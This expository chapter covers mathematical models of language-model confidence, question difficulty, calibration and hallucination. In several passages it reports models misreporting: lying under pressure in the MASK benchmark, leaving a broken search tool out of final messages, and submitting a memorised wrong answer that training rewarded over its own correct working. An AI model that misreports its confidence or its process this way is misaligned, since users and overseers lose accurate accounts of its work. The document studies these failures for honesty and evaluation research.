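# Mathematical models of confidence, task difficulty and misreporting in language models

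## Wrong answers, overconfidence and misreports

A language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, each piece depending on the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people use them to look up facts, solve problems and write software. Some of their answers are wrong, and readers often can't tell from the wording. Researchers have proposed several simple mathematical models that relate the difficulty of a question to the system's chance of being right, the confidence it has and expresses, and what it stands to gain by answering anyway.

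Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a typical example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On 11 November 2025, they asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered that the meaning depends on context, but listed "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude named an investment fund that trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong, and none of the chatbots replied that it did not know or asked where the letters came from.

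### Three causes of the same text

The wording of the DeepSeek answer doesn't show what went wrong inside the system. The model may have lacked the ability to answer because it had no useful information about PGGB, so even its best attempt was bound to fail. It may have been badly calibrated, giving its guess a 90% chance of being right when such guesses are right 10% of the time. Or the answer may have been a misreport, in which the model's internal state represented the guess as unlikely to be right, or favoured another expansion of PGGB, while the text presented the guess as fact.

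These causes need different fixes. A search tool or more training data can supply a missing fact, but neither does much for a model that rates its chances correctly and then misreports them. Causes can also combine, since a lack of ability explains why an answer is wrong but not why the text shows no doubt. Sometimes the missing doubt needs little explanation. A model that is right on 99 of every 100 answers it rates at 99% will still get one wrong, and few readers would have wanted a warning on that answer.

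### The basic terms

Success probability is the chance that a given model answers a given question correctly. If the model answers correctly in 30 of 100 tries, the estimate is about 0.3. A question is difficult for a model if its success probability is low, so a question that is difficult for one model may be easy for another. Difficulty in this sense does not measure how hard an answer is to check.

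Held confidence is the model's internal estimate that its answer is right. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 as the next word of its answer, that probability is one measure of its held confidence. Researchers also measure it from the agreement between repeated samples and from activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it computes. These methods can disagree, so a figure for held confidence is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it. Stated confidence is what the model tells the reader, such as "I am 80% sure it is Paris". In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) list the probability of the answer's words as the simplest measure of certainty and warn that a model's statements about its certainty are often unreliable.

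Calibration is agreement between confidence and the frequency of being right. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence. Calibration is less demanding than accuracy, since a model that knows nothing about a set of four-option questions and gives each guess 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that a small model that knows no Māori can simply say so, whereas a model that knows some Māori has to work out how confident to be. The confidence a model holds and the confidence it states can each be well or badly calibrated, independently of the other.

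Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know" or asking for more context. In the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show a model failing to abstain. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The variation suggests that the model had low confidence, at least as measured by repeated sampling, but each reply gave only a date, with no expression of doubt.

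A confident error is a wrong answer that expresses no doubt, whatever the cause. "Confident" describes the text, so a model with a held confidence of 0.1 makes a confident error if it states a wrong answer without hedging. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) want to reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors and count wrong answers that express uncertainty separately. They examined 91 papers on hallucination from five leading conferences and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought researchers should separate the two kinds of error, but only 4 had done so in their own work. Published hallucination rates may therefore include wrong answers that expressed uncertainty.

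A single wrong answer cannot show whether the model lacked the fact. Kim and colleagues test for this by asking again with up to 30 rewordings that add no hints, and with different instructions and sampling settings. They label the information as present if any version produces the right answer, and as probably absent or inaccessible otherwise. The labels stabilize after about ten rewordings, but another rewording could still produce the first right answer to a question, and later wrong answers don't reverse that label. The number of errors that no version corrects is therefore an upper limit on the number caused by missing knowledge.

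Simhi and colleagues tested a similar division with a different method on three open models of seven to nine billion parameters. They used steering, which alters a model's activations while it answers and can only help if the right answer is already in the network. Steering removed up to 22% of the errors the models made despite knowing the answer, and under 8% of the errors they made when they didn't know it. This gap supports the division, although most errors in both groups remained.

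### When an answer contradicts what the model holds

A misreport is an answer or stated confidence that differs from the model's internal answer or confidence. For example, a model misreports its confidence if it internally assigns a guess a 20% chance of being correct but describes it as certain. To detect a misreport, a researcher needs evidence of the internal answer or confidence from a source other than the suspect response.

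*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's answers under two conditions. It asks the model a factual question neutrally, three times, and treats a consistent answer as the model's belief. It also places the model in a situation that favours a false statement, such as writing a press release, and compares what the model asserts there with its belief. "Belief" here means a stable answer in the absence of pressure and does not imply a humanlike mind. A belief is inaccurate if it differs from the facts, while a statement is a lie if it differs from the speaker's belief and the speaker intends the listener to accept it. Ren and colleagues build that intent into their scenarios but do not check for it separately. This is a reason to prefer the word "misreport", which does not imply intent, where intent is in doubt.

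Wrong answers can become less common while misreports become more common. Across 27 models available by early 2025, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the amount of computation spent on training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). The models are old and the correlation does not show that scale causes dishonesty, but it does show that an accuracy score cannot substitute for an honesty score. A misreport can also be true, since a model that holds a false belief and asserts the opposite under pressure may happen to be correct.

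If a model answers a question wrongly but gives the right answer under another wording, it knows the answer in some sense, but this is weaker evidence of a misreport. Simhi and colleagues describe errors made despite knowledge as "dishonest". Kim and colleagues compare such errors to a well-known slip in people. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. They are not lying, because the question didn't bring that knowledge to mind, and a language model may make errors for the same reason. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) uses "lying" more strictly, only for cases in which the model knows the true answer and also has an incentive to give a false one.

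Developers now measure wrong answers and misreports separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document for one of the company's recent models, reports factual errors in one chapter and deceptive interactions in another. One deception test gives the model a task that calls for a web search while the search tool is broken, and counts how often the final message fails to mention this. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra at the highest reasoning setting. An answer that leaves this out misleads the reader about how it was produced, even if every fact in it is correct.

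### How a reward becomes an incentive

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model assigns probabilities to the next word at each point in an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next word a little more probable. OpenAI points out that the text has no labels marking statements as true or false. Spelling follows common patterns, and large models rarely get it wrong. An obscure person's birthday follows no pattern, but a fluent sentence about it still needs a date, so the model supplies one. In the second stage, the model answers prompts, a person or a program scores the answers, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the average score. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) expresses the usual objective as the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version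 of the model.

If confident guesses earn more reward on average than admissions of ignorance, training makes confident guesses more frequent. Reward is an incentive only in this sense, and the model does not have to want points or represent the scoring rule. Tests can have the same effect even when they are not used as a training reward. Developers choose data, architectures and algorithms partly by benchmark results, as Kalai and colleagues observe, so behaviour that benchmarks favour tends to persist.

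Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes an unusually visible case of misreporting. During training, the model worked on a geometry problem whose answer was 24 square centimetres. It computed 24, wrote 48, corrected itself, wrote 48 again, and submitted 48. The answer key was wrong, and training had rewarded 48. Anthropic's researchers found a feature inside the network that promoted "48" and was active while the model was still processing the problem statement, which suggests that the model had memorised the faulty answer. The final answer was a misreport by the model's own working. One could object that the network held both answers, one calculated and one memorised, so neither alone counts as what the model holds. Anthropic does not expect the behaviour to occur often outside training.

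### Expected score

The expected score of a bet is the average it would earn over many repetitions. Suppose that a quiz contestant has a 30% chance of answering correctly, and that the quiz gives 1 point for a right answer and takes 1 away for a wrong one. The expected score of answering is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4.

Passing earns 0, so the contestant should pass. If the quiz drops the penalty, the same guess is worth 0.3 and the contestant should guess, even though they know no more than before.

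Most tests of language models have no penalty for wrong answers. OpenAI gives the example of a model that guesses a birthday at random. The guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, or about 0.003 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, the company's gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, despite almost three times as many errors. These figures do not explain why o4-mini guessed so much, because a model that overrates its chances of being right would produce the same results.

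### What the formal models are for

A formal model uses a few equations to relate the quantities its author thinks matter, such as the probability of success and the penalty for an error, and assumes that everything else about the real system can be ignored. The equations predict the direction of an effect. For example, if the score shapes behaviour, a higher penalty should lead to more abstention. An experiment that raised the penalty without changing abstention would count against the model, at least for the system tested. The model usually can't predict exact percentages, because they depend on constants that have to be estimated from data.

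Difficulty models express the success probability as a function of a feature of the question, such as the number of steps needed to solve it. Confidence models describe how a system's held and stated confidence change as the success probability falls. Threshold models compare the expected score of answering with that of abstaining. Combined models use all three to predict whether confident errors become more or less common as questions get harder. Consistency models compare a system's answers to related questions to separate misreports from mistakes. Reporting games add a user, who decides how much to rely on the confidence the system states.

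Four symbols are enough for most of this.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Success probability | Chance that a given model answers a given question correctly | p = 0.3: right in about 3 tries out of 10 |
| L | Error penalty | Points lost for a wrong answer, when a right one earns 1 and an abstention 0 | L = 3: one error cancels three right answers |
| t | Answer threshold | Success probability above which answering scores better than abstaining; L/(1 + L) if the grader catches every error | L = 3 gives t = 0.75 |
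| f | Acceptance rate | Share of wrong answers that a grader or user takes to be right | f = 0.2: one wrong answer in five passes |

Mathematical notation varies from paper to paper. In the theorems of Kalai and colleagues, p is the distribution of the training text and delta is a measure of miscalibration, but other authors use the same Greek letters for unrelated scores. Writing out terms such as "miscalibration" avoids this confusion.

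## Difficulty and the chance of being right

All of these models depend on the success probability p, so they require an explanation of why p is high for one question and low for another. Difficulty is a useful explanation when a curve relates p to something researchers can measure separately, such as the language model's results on other questions, the number of steps in a solution, or how often a fact appears in the training text.

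### The logistic curve

Item response theory is a branch of statistics that grew up around school exams. It gives every test-taker an ability and every question a difficulty, both on the same scale. In the simplest version, the Rasch or one-parameter logistic model, the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between the two:

p = 1/(1 + e^(difficulty − ability)),

where e is about 2.718.

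| Difficulty minus ability | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability p | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

A model has an even chance of answering a question correctly when the question's difficulty equals the model's ability. Each further unit of difficulty divides the odds of success by e, so the odds are about 1 to 2.7 when difficulty exceeds ability by 1, and 1 to 7.4 when it exceeds ability by 2. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged.

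Researchers estimate models' abilities and questions' difficulties together, from a table of which models answered which questions correctly. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that a raw failure rate, though simpler, ignores how capable the failing models are. This omission matters most when different models attempt different questions, because a 50% failure rate among weak models suggests an easier question than the same rate among strong ones. If every model attempts every question equally often, the one-parameter curve puts the questions in the same order as their failure rates and changes only the spacing between them.

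The curve also holds for new models. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, fitted it to the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six datasets and sorted the questions into ten bands of difficulty. The accuracy of Qwen3 models, which were not used in the fit, fell steadily from the easiest band to the hardest.

Its main restriction is that the order of question difficulty must be the same for every language model, so it cannot represent one model being better at algebra and another at birthdays. It also makes p approach zero on very hard questions, although random guessing on a four-option test succeeds a quarter of the time. Adding a guessing floor of 0.25 fixes this and raises p at a gap of 2 from 0.12 to 0.34. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that difficulties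 estimated from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those estimated from large samples of people. Sun and colleagues used only 12 models for most of their 25 benchmarks, though they judged this enough after a leave-one-out check.

### The chain model

Some tasks are hard because they are long. Suppose that a task has n steps, that each step succeeds with probability q regardless of the others, and that a single error ruins the result. Then

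p = q^n.

| Steps n, with q = 0.98 | 10 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability p | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) credits the familiar form of this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who in 2023 applied it to every token, or piece of text, that a language model writes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to show that the chance of success drops to a chosen level s after ln(s)/ln(q) steps. For a 50% chance of success, this gives about 34 steps at q = 0.98 and 69 steps at q = 0.99. Halving the error rate per step doubles the length of task the model can manage, so a seemingly trivial gain on single-step tests can matter a great deal on long tasks.

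Sinha and colleagues then tested the assumptions. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and asked for a running total, one word per turn. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, yet the chance that it had made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation to make a chosen share of the earlier totals wrong. The more errors they inserted, the worse the models did at turn 100, so the steps were not independent. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not.

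Measured success rates fall both below and above the chain's predictions. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the model Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so the chain predicts 0.758^4, or 33.0%, for tasks about four times as long, but the model completed 22.2% of them. Average success across the study's ten models, however, rose from 50.5% on long tasks to 52.1% on very long ones, where the chain predicts a fall.

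The assumption that all steps are equally difficult is another idealisation. *LEAD* (2026) reports that errors on long puzzles concentrate on a few hard steps. If a task has 39 steps with a success probability of 0.999 each and one with 0.5, its overall success probability is 0.48. For 40 steps at 0.98 each, it is 0.45. The overall success rate barely distinguishes the two tasks, although a developer could greatly improve the first by fixing a single step.

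In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and no response removed the error in any run. This fits the assumption that errors are permanent, but the sample contains only failed runs, so it excludes any in which an agent corrected itself and succeeded.

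Researchers also measure a task's length by the time a person needs to complete it. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human time. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and 80% of tasks about a third of an hour long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, reported that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time are only a quarter to a sixth as long as those they complete half the time. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the constant rate and concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task proceeds.

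That conclusion may not follow either. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a mixture of tasks with different constant failure rates can produce the same curve. If half the tasks have q = 0.99 and half have q = 0.90, 37% of attempts fail over the first ten steps. Over the next ten, only 25% of the remaining attempts fail, because most attempts at the harder tasks have already failed. The failure rate seems to decline although it is constant within every task.

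In four experiments on two open reasoning models, Zhao also found that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the same opening steps each time. The value of q therefore depends partly on the task around the step. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent compounding a useful null model but not a confirmed law, which seems about right. The chain is useful for rough estimates and for detecting when something other than independent compounding affects accuracy.

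### Difficulty that comes from the training data

A question can need only one step and still be hard. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the year *The Shining* was published. The year is an arbitrary fact, so a model has to learn it from text that contains it, whereas a model can work out a systematic fact such as 17 + 38 = 55.

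Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate for such cases by showing that producing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. They divide all the plausible texts that a model could write into valid texts and errors, count "I don't know" as valid, and assume that the training text contains no errors. They then imagine a test. Half of its items are valid texts, which appear as often as in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. The language model takes the test without further training: a text counts as "judged valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The misclassification rate is the share of items on which this judgement is wrong. The result is

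error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid texts / number of errors) − miscalibration,

where the error rate is the share of the model's own output that is wrong.

An example with 1,000 possible errors shows where the factor of 2 comes from. Each error makes up 1/2,000 of the test. If the model classifies an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above 1/1,000, so it writes the error more than twice as often as the test contains it. Valid texts that the model classifies as invalid lead to errors less directly. Suppose these texts make up 10% of the training text and therefore 5% of the test. Texts at or below the 1/1,000 threshold also make up 10% of a calibrated model's output. Valid texts can fill only a little of that 10% because each has such a low probability, so errors must fill the rest.

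The lower bound on the error rate subtracts the ratio of valid texts to errors, to allow for the small amount of probability that a model can place on valid texts while keeping each one below the classification threshold. The ratio is small for a birthday question, which has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". For a true-or-false question, the ratio is so large that the bound is useless, and Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple choice.

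Miscalibration has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere. It is the difference between the share of the model's output made up of texts above the threshold and the share of the training text made up of those same texts. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything makes no errors but can be badly miscalibrated in this sense, because the training text usually gives an answer.

A model with no information about someone's birthday illustrates how the terms combine. It gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, which is just under the threshold of 1/364, so every date is classified as invalid. This is wrong for the valid half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 0.5. The miscalibration is zero. Ignoring "I don't know" responses, the bound on the error rate is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 0.997. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 0.997.

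### Facts seen once

Applying the bound to birthdays in general requires knowing how many are missing from the training text. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this from the text itself. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 recorded sightings are of species that appear only once in the list, the chance that the next sighting is a new species is about 20%. By the same reasoning, Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

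The share of birthdays seen once estimates how often a question will concern a birthday that the model has never seen, though the model need not get the birthdays seen once wrong. Kalai and colleagues point out that nothing in the model depends on an unseen date, so the true date can be treated as if it were chosen at random after training. The model's judgements about it are then right half the time on average. The lower bound on the error rate doubles this misclassification rate, so it includes the whole share of questions about unseen birthdays. They also describe a program that memorises every date it has seen and guesses evenly among dates for the rest. It is calibrated and its error rate is close to the bound, so no proof could raise the bound by much.

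The 20% figure leaves out a term for sampling error that the full theorem subtracts, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With this term included, the minimum error rate for a calibrated model is about 8% with a million examples and about 19% with a billion. When every fact appears many times, as with the capitals of countries, the theorem sets no minimum error rate, though models may still make errors for other reasons. Kalai and colleagues note that models have often invented book and article references, even though such references tend to recur in the training data.

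Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models small enough to control fully. They trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 film facts at a time and varied the share that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, false statements rose from about 0 to about 50% of output. Miscalibration also rose, which is why the error rate can stay below the share of once-seen facts. The researchers then deliberately made a small language model, T5-Small, overconfident by repeating 5% of its training examples ten times late in training. False statements fell by about 40%, while the accuracy of prompted recall stayed about the same. In two GPT-2 models, the same approach reduced false statements by only 8–10%, and only when the repetition came early. The experiments support the direction of the theory, but the models were far smaller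 than those in use.

The bound applies to pretrained models because pretraining keeps miscalibration small. If giving more or less probability to all the texts above the threshold would improve the model's predictions, training would tend to make that change. Later training has other objectives, and OpenAI shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The bound gives no useful minimum error rate for a model whose miscalibration is large. It also doesn't make errors inevitable for every system. OpenAI gives the counterexample of a system that answers questions using a database of stored answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to anything else.

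However, poor calibration alone does not keep a model from making errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that a model that produces statements outside its training data will, with high probability, produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. Their proof uses an earlier version of the theory, which assumes that all unseen statements look equally likely to be true. The database avoids errors because it never produces a new statement.

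### Four meanings of "difficulty"

Papers use the word for at least four quantities.

| Quantity | What it describes | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating | How hard the question is for people | School grade, expert score, number of solution steps |
| Measured failure rate | How often a given model gets it wrong | Repeated attempts, marked against an answer key |
| Model's own rating | How hard the model says it is | Ask the model |
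| Checking effort | How much work it takes to verify an answer | Time, cost or tools that a checker needs |

In this chapter's curves, difficulty is the measured failure rate, adjusted for ability where several models are involved. Human ratings are a poor substitute for it. Kordi and colleagues compared their difficulty estimates with school grades, expert scores, question length and similar measures, and mostly found weak correlations or none. The highest correlations were 0.56 for answer length on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. On MATH, the correlation for the number of steps was −0.08. If a researcher sorts questions by human rating and a model's confidence stays the same, the reason may be that the questions were about equally hard for the model.

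A model's own rating is a report like any other, and such ratings barely correlate with the model's success. The effort needed to check an answer can vary independently of the other quantities. Finding the prime factors of a very large number is hard, but checking them takes one multiplication. Guessing a stranger's birthday takes no effort, but checking the guess may require a visit to an archive. Checking effort affects p only indirectly, through training, which rewards errors that nobody catches.

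### A trick question and a question with no answer

In 2025, OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". People can answer this easily and check the answer in seconds. The model answered "2" or "3" in all ten attempts. The question was therefore hard for that model, although ten attempts give only a rough estimate of p, since a model with p = 0.2 would fail all ten about one time in nine. The likely cause is that the model receives the word as the chunks D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as separate letters. The same question is easy for DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word before answering and counts the letters reliably.

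Questions with no answer are harder to place on a difficulty scale. A model that guesses evenly at an unlisted birthday has a p of 1/365, which a new document could raise to nearly 1. But "Which king ruled France in 1900?" has no answer, because France was a republic, so p is 0 for every model that gives a name. The logistic curve reaches 0 only at infinite difficulty, so fitting it to a question that every model fails gives no finite estimate without further assumptions. OpenAI concludes that accuracy will never reach 100% at any model size, because some real questions are unanswerable.

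A capable model can still identify the false premise and reply that France had no king in 1900. If the answer key lists this reply as correct, the question becomes an ordinary one with a success probability above zero. If the reply is scored as an abstention, p stays at 0 and the model gets no credit for correcting the premise.

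## Confidence that does not fall as fast as ability

A language model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its probability of success on both easy and hard questions. In most experiments, confidence falls more slowly than the probability of success as questions get harder, which leaves it too high on hard questions. The size of the gap depends partly on how researchers measure confidence.

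### Four ways to measure confidence

The most direct measure of held confidence is the probability that the model gives to its own answer. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher takes the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A to D as the next token, rescales them to add up to 1, and records the one for the letter the model chose. This works badly when the model reasons in writing first, because once it has written "so the answer must be C", the letter C is almost certain to come next, however poor the reasoning was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that this problem biases their own comparison of token probabilities with stated confidence.

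Longer answers need another method, because a model can word the same answer in many ways and spread its probability among them. Researchers ask the model the same question several times and group the replies by meaning. If four of five replies name Paris and one names Lyon, counting gives Paris a confidence of 0.8. A refinement called semantic entropy weights each group by the probability of its wordings and computes a single number for the spread across groups, which is higher when the model is less certain. Under either method, a model that makes the same mistake every time scores as fully confident.

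Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Like counting repeated answers, this works with any chatbot. Models tend to round the number, as people do. In experiments by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the confidence figures that ordinary chat models stated on one set of questions were multiples of 5%, compared with fewer than 1% of token probabilities.

Finally, researchers can look for confidence in a model's activations. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in *The Value Axis*. They used 300 artificial conversations in which an assistant edits paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt. From the first paragraph written after the assistant discovered the rule, they took the average activations after the dash and subtracted the average activations before it. The result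 is a direction in activation space that should correspond to being on the right track.

They then had Qwen solve 455 competition mathematics problems and asked it 100 times per problem whether its answer was correct. When a problem on which Qwen mostly replied "yes" was compared with one of the others, the reading along this direction just before the reply was higher for the "yes" problem more than 75% of the time. Pushing the activations along the direction also made Qwen reply "yes" more often, so the direction influences stated confidence as well as predicting it. Because the reading is not a probability, it can rank answers by confidence but can't show on its own whether the confidence is too high.

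Different ways of measuring a model's confidence in the same answers can give very different results. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2024) asked three models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 and, separately, to think again about their answers. On 250 questions about formal fallacies, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo gave every answer a confidence of 100, although no model got more than 70% right at the first attempt. When asked to think again, GPT-4o kept most of its answers, while GPT-4 Turbo changed many. Changing an answer may indicate low confidence, but the request to think again also puts pressure on the model, and small changes in its wording affected how often models changed their answers.

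### How closely stated confidence follows held confidence

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares stated and internal confidence in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The models did eight classification tasks, ranging from grammar judgements to the broad exam MMLU, and two tasks with free-form answers. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The paper compares this rating with the probability of the chosen option or, for free-form answers, with the semantic entropy of five samples.

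The two measures had a correlation of 0.48 when the classification results were averaged for each combination of task, model and prompt. Much of this correlation arose because instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, scored higher on both measures than base models. Among the instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation was about zero. Across individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.135, and a correlation of that size accounts for less than 2% of the variation in either measure.

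One reason is that the models used little of the rating scale. A model that rates nearly every answer 8 or 10 cannot express the difference between a probability of 0.6 and one of 0.95. The larger instruction-tuned models also gave most of their chosen answers probabilities close to 1, which left little variation for the ratings to correlate with. A low correlation therefore doesn't show that a model conceals its doubts. Zhang and colleagues compare stated confidence to a lossy channel, which drops detail between the model's internal state and the text.

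The same study tested whether the two measures of confidence are less correlated on harder tasks. Across classification tasks, it related this correlation to accuracy, rescaled so that chance performance is 0 and perfect performance is 1. The correlation tended to be lower on harder tasks, but the estimated slope of 0.36 had a 95% confidence interval from −0.84 to 1.56, which includes zero. The models had low accuracy but a high correlation on one task, Ruin Names, in which a model picks the humorous misspelling of a film's or artist's name. Without this task, the slope was 1.07, with an interval from 0.08 to 2.06.

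Eight tasks are too few to settle the question, and the result is weak because it depends on leaving one of them out. Within individual models, the relation had the expected direction in 20 of 29, though its average size was again uncertain. Difficulty may weaken the link between held and stated confidence, but it clearly isn't the main influence on it.

Even a poor confidence rating has some use. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano answer each question 16 times, a simple majority vote was right 73% of the time. Weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence raised this to 78%.

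### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists were studying how people's confidence varies with difficulty before language models existed. A typical question is whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population. The participant picks one and gives a confidence between 50%, for a pure guess, and 100%. According to *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000), Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported the hard-easy effect in 1977. People were overconfident on question sets where they got less than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets.

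A straight line is the simplest model of it. Let s be a language model's average stated confidence on questions with success probability p, and suppose that

s = 0.35 + 0.6p.

The constants are illustrative. Perfect calibration would be s = p, so this line is too flat. The five success probabilities from the logistic curve give the following values of s.

| Difficulty minus ability | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
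|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability p | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Stated confidence s | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Overconfidence, s − p | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

From the easiest questions to the hardest, p falls by 0.76 but s falls by only 0.46. The model is perfectly calibrated where p = 0.35 + 0.6p, which gives p = 0.35/0.4 = 0.875. On easier questions it is underconfident, stating 95% confidence even when p = 1.

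The model overstates its confidence on hard questions even though it gains nothing by doing so, because its confidence changes by only 60% as much as p. If its held confidence follows the same line, its stated confidence matches a badly calibrated estimate and is not a misreport. Because of this flattening, a model that answers whenever its confidence passes a threshold will still attempt too many hard questions.

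If stated confidence s followed a straight line exactly, it would be easy to correct. The line keeps questions in the right order, so a user who knew the constants could calculate the probability of a correct answer as p = (s − 0.35)/0.6 and read a stated 65% as 50%. Real reports scatter around any such line, and rescaling cannot recover the information lost to that scatter.

### Explanations from research on people

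Random error in reporting is enough to make reported confidence fall more slowly than ability. Suppose someone has a 90% chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 50% chance on each hard one. They know these chances exactly, but one time in five they report the wrong figure, 50% for an easy question or 90% for a hard one. Their average reported confidence is then 82% on easy questions and 58% on hard ones. It falls by 24 points when the chance of success falls by 40, a slope of 0.6 instead of 1.

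When the same answers are grouped by reported confidence, the person looks overconfident at high reports, despite looking underconfident on easy questions. Of the 100 answers reported at 90%, 80 are to easy questions and 20 are to hard ones, so 82% are right. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and found both overconfidence and underconfidence in the same data, depending on the method of analysis. They reproduced the pattern with a model that adds random error to true judgements to produce the reports.

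It can also be sensible for confidence to fall more slowly than ability. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) gave 82 students a series of ten-question quizzes and asked them afterwards to estimate their scores.

| Quiz | Average score | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 |

Moore and Healy explain this as shrinkage toward a prior expectation. A student who expected to score 5 on a quiz and leaves feeling that they scored 9 should estimate a score in between, because the feeling may be partly wrong. If such feelings are right on average, the average estimate will fall between the prior expectation and the true score. The flattened line has this form, since 0.35 + 0.6p equals 0.6 × p + 0.4 × 0.875. A system on this line gives 60% weight to its actual chance of answering the question correctly and 40%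 to a prior expectation of being right 87.5% of the time.

Shrinkage can produce a hard-easy effect even in someone who is perfectly calibrated. Suppose that, on the same 200 questions, a person misjudges whether a question is easy or hard one time in five and adjusts their confidence to account for this. The correct confidence is then 82% for a question that seems easy and 58% for one that seems hard, and answers given at 82% are right 82% of the time. But average confidence is 63% on the questions that are actually hard, which is 13 points too high, and 77% on the easy ones, which is 13 points too low.

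Researchers may be able to tell the two accounts apart by sorting answers by stated confidence. With answers sorted this way, random error makes the reports too extreme, while sensible shrinkage leaves them accurate as long as the prior suits the questions. Grieco and Hogarth tested Moore and Healy's account in four experiments and found that it predicted how people estimated their own performance, but not how they ranked themselves against others.

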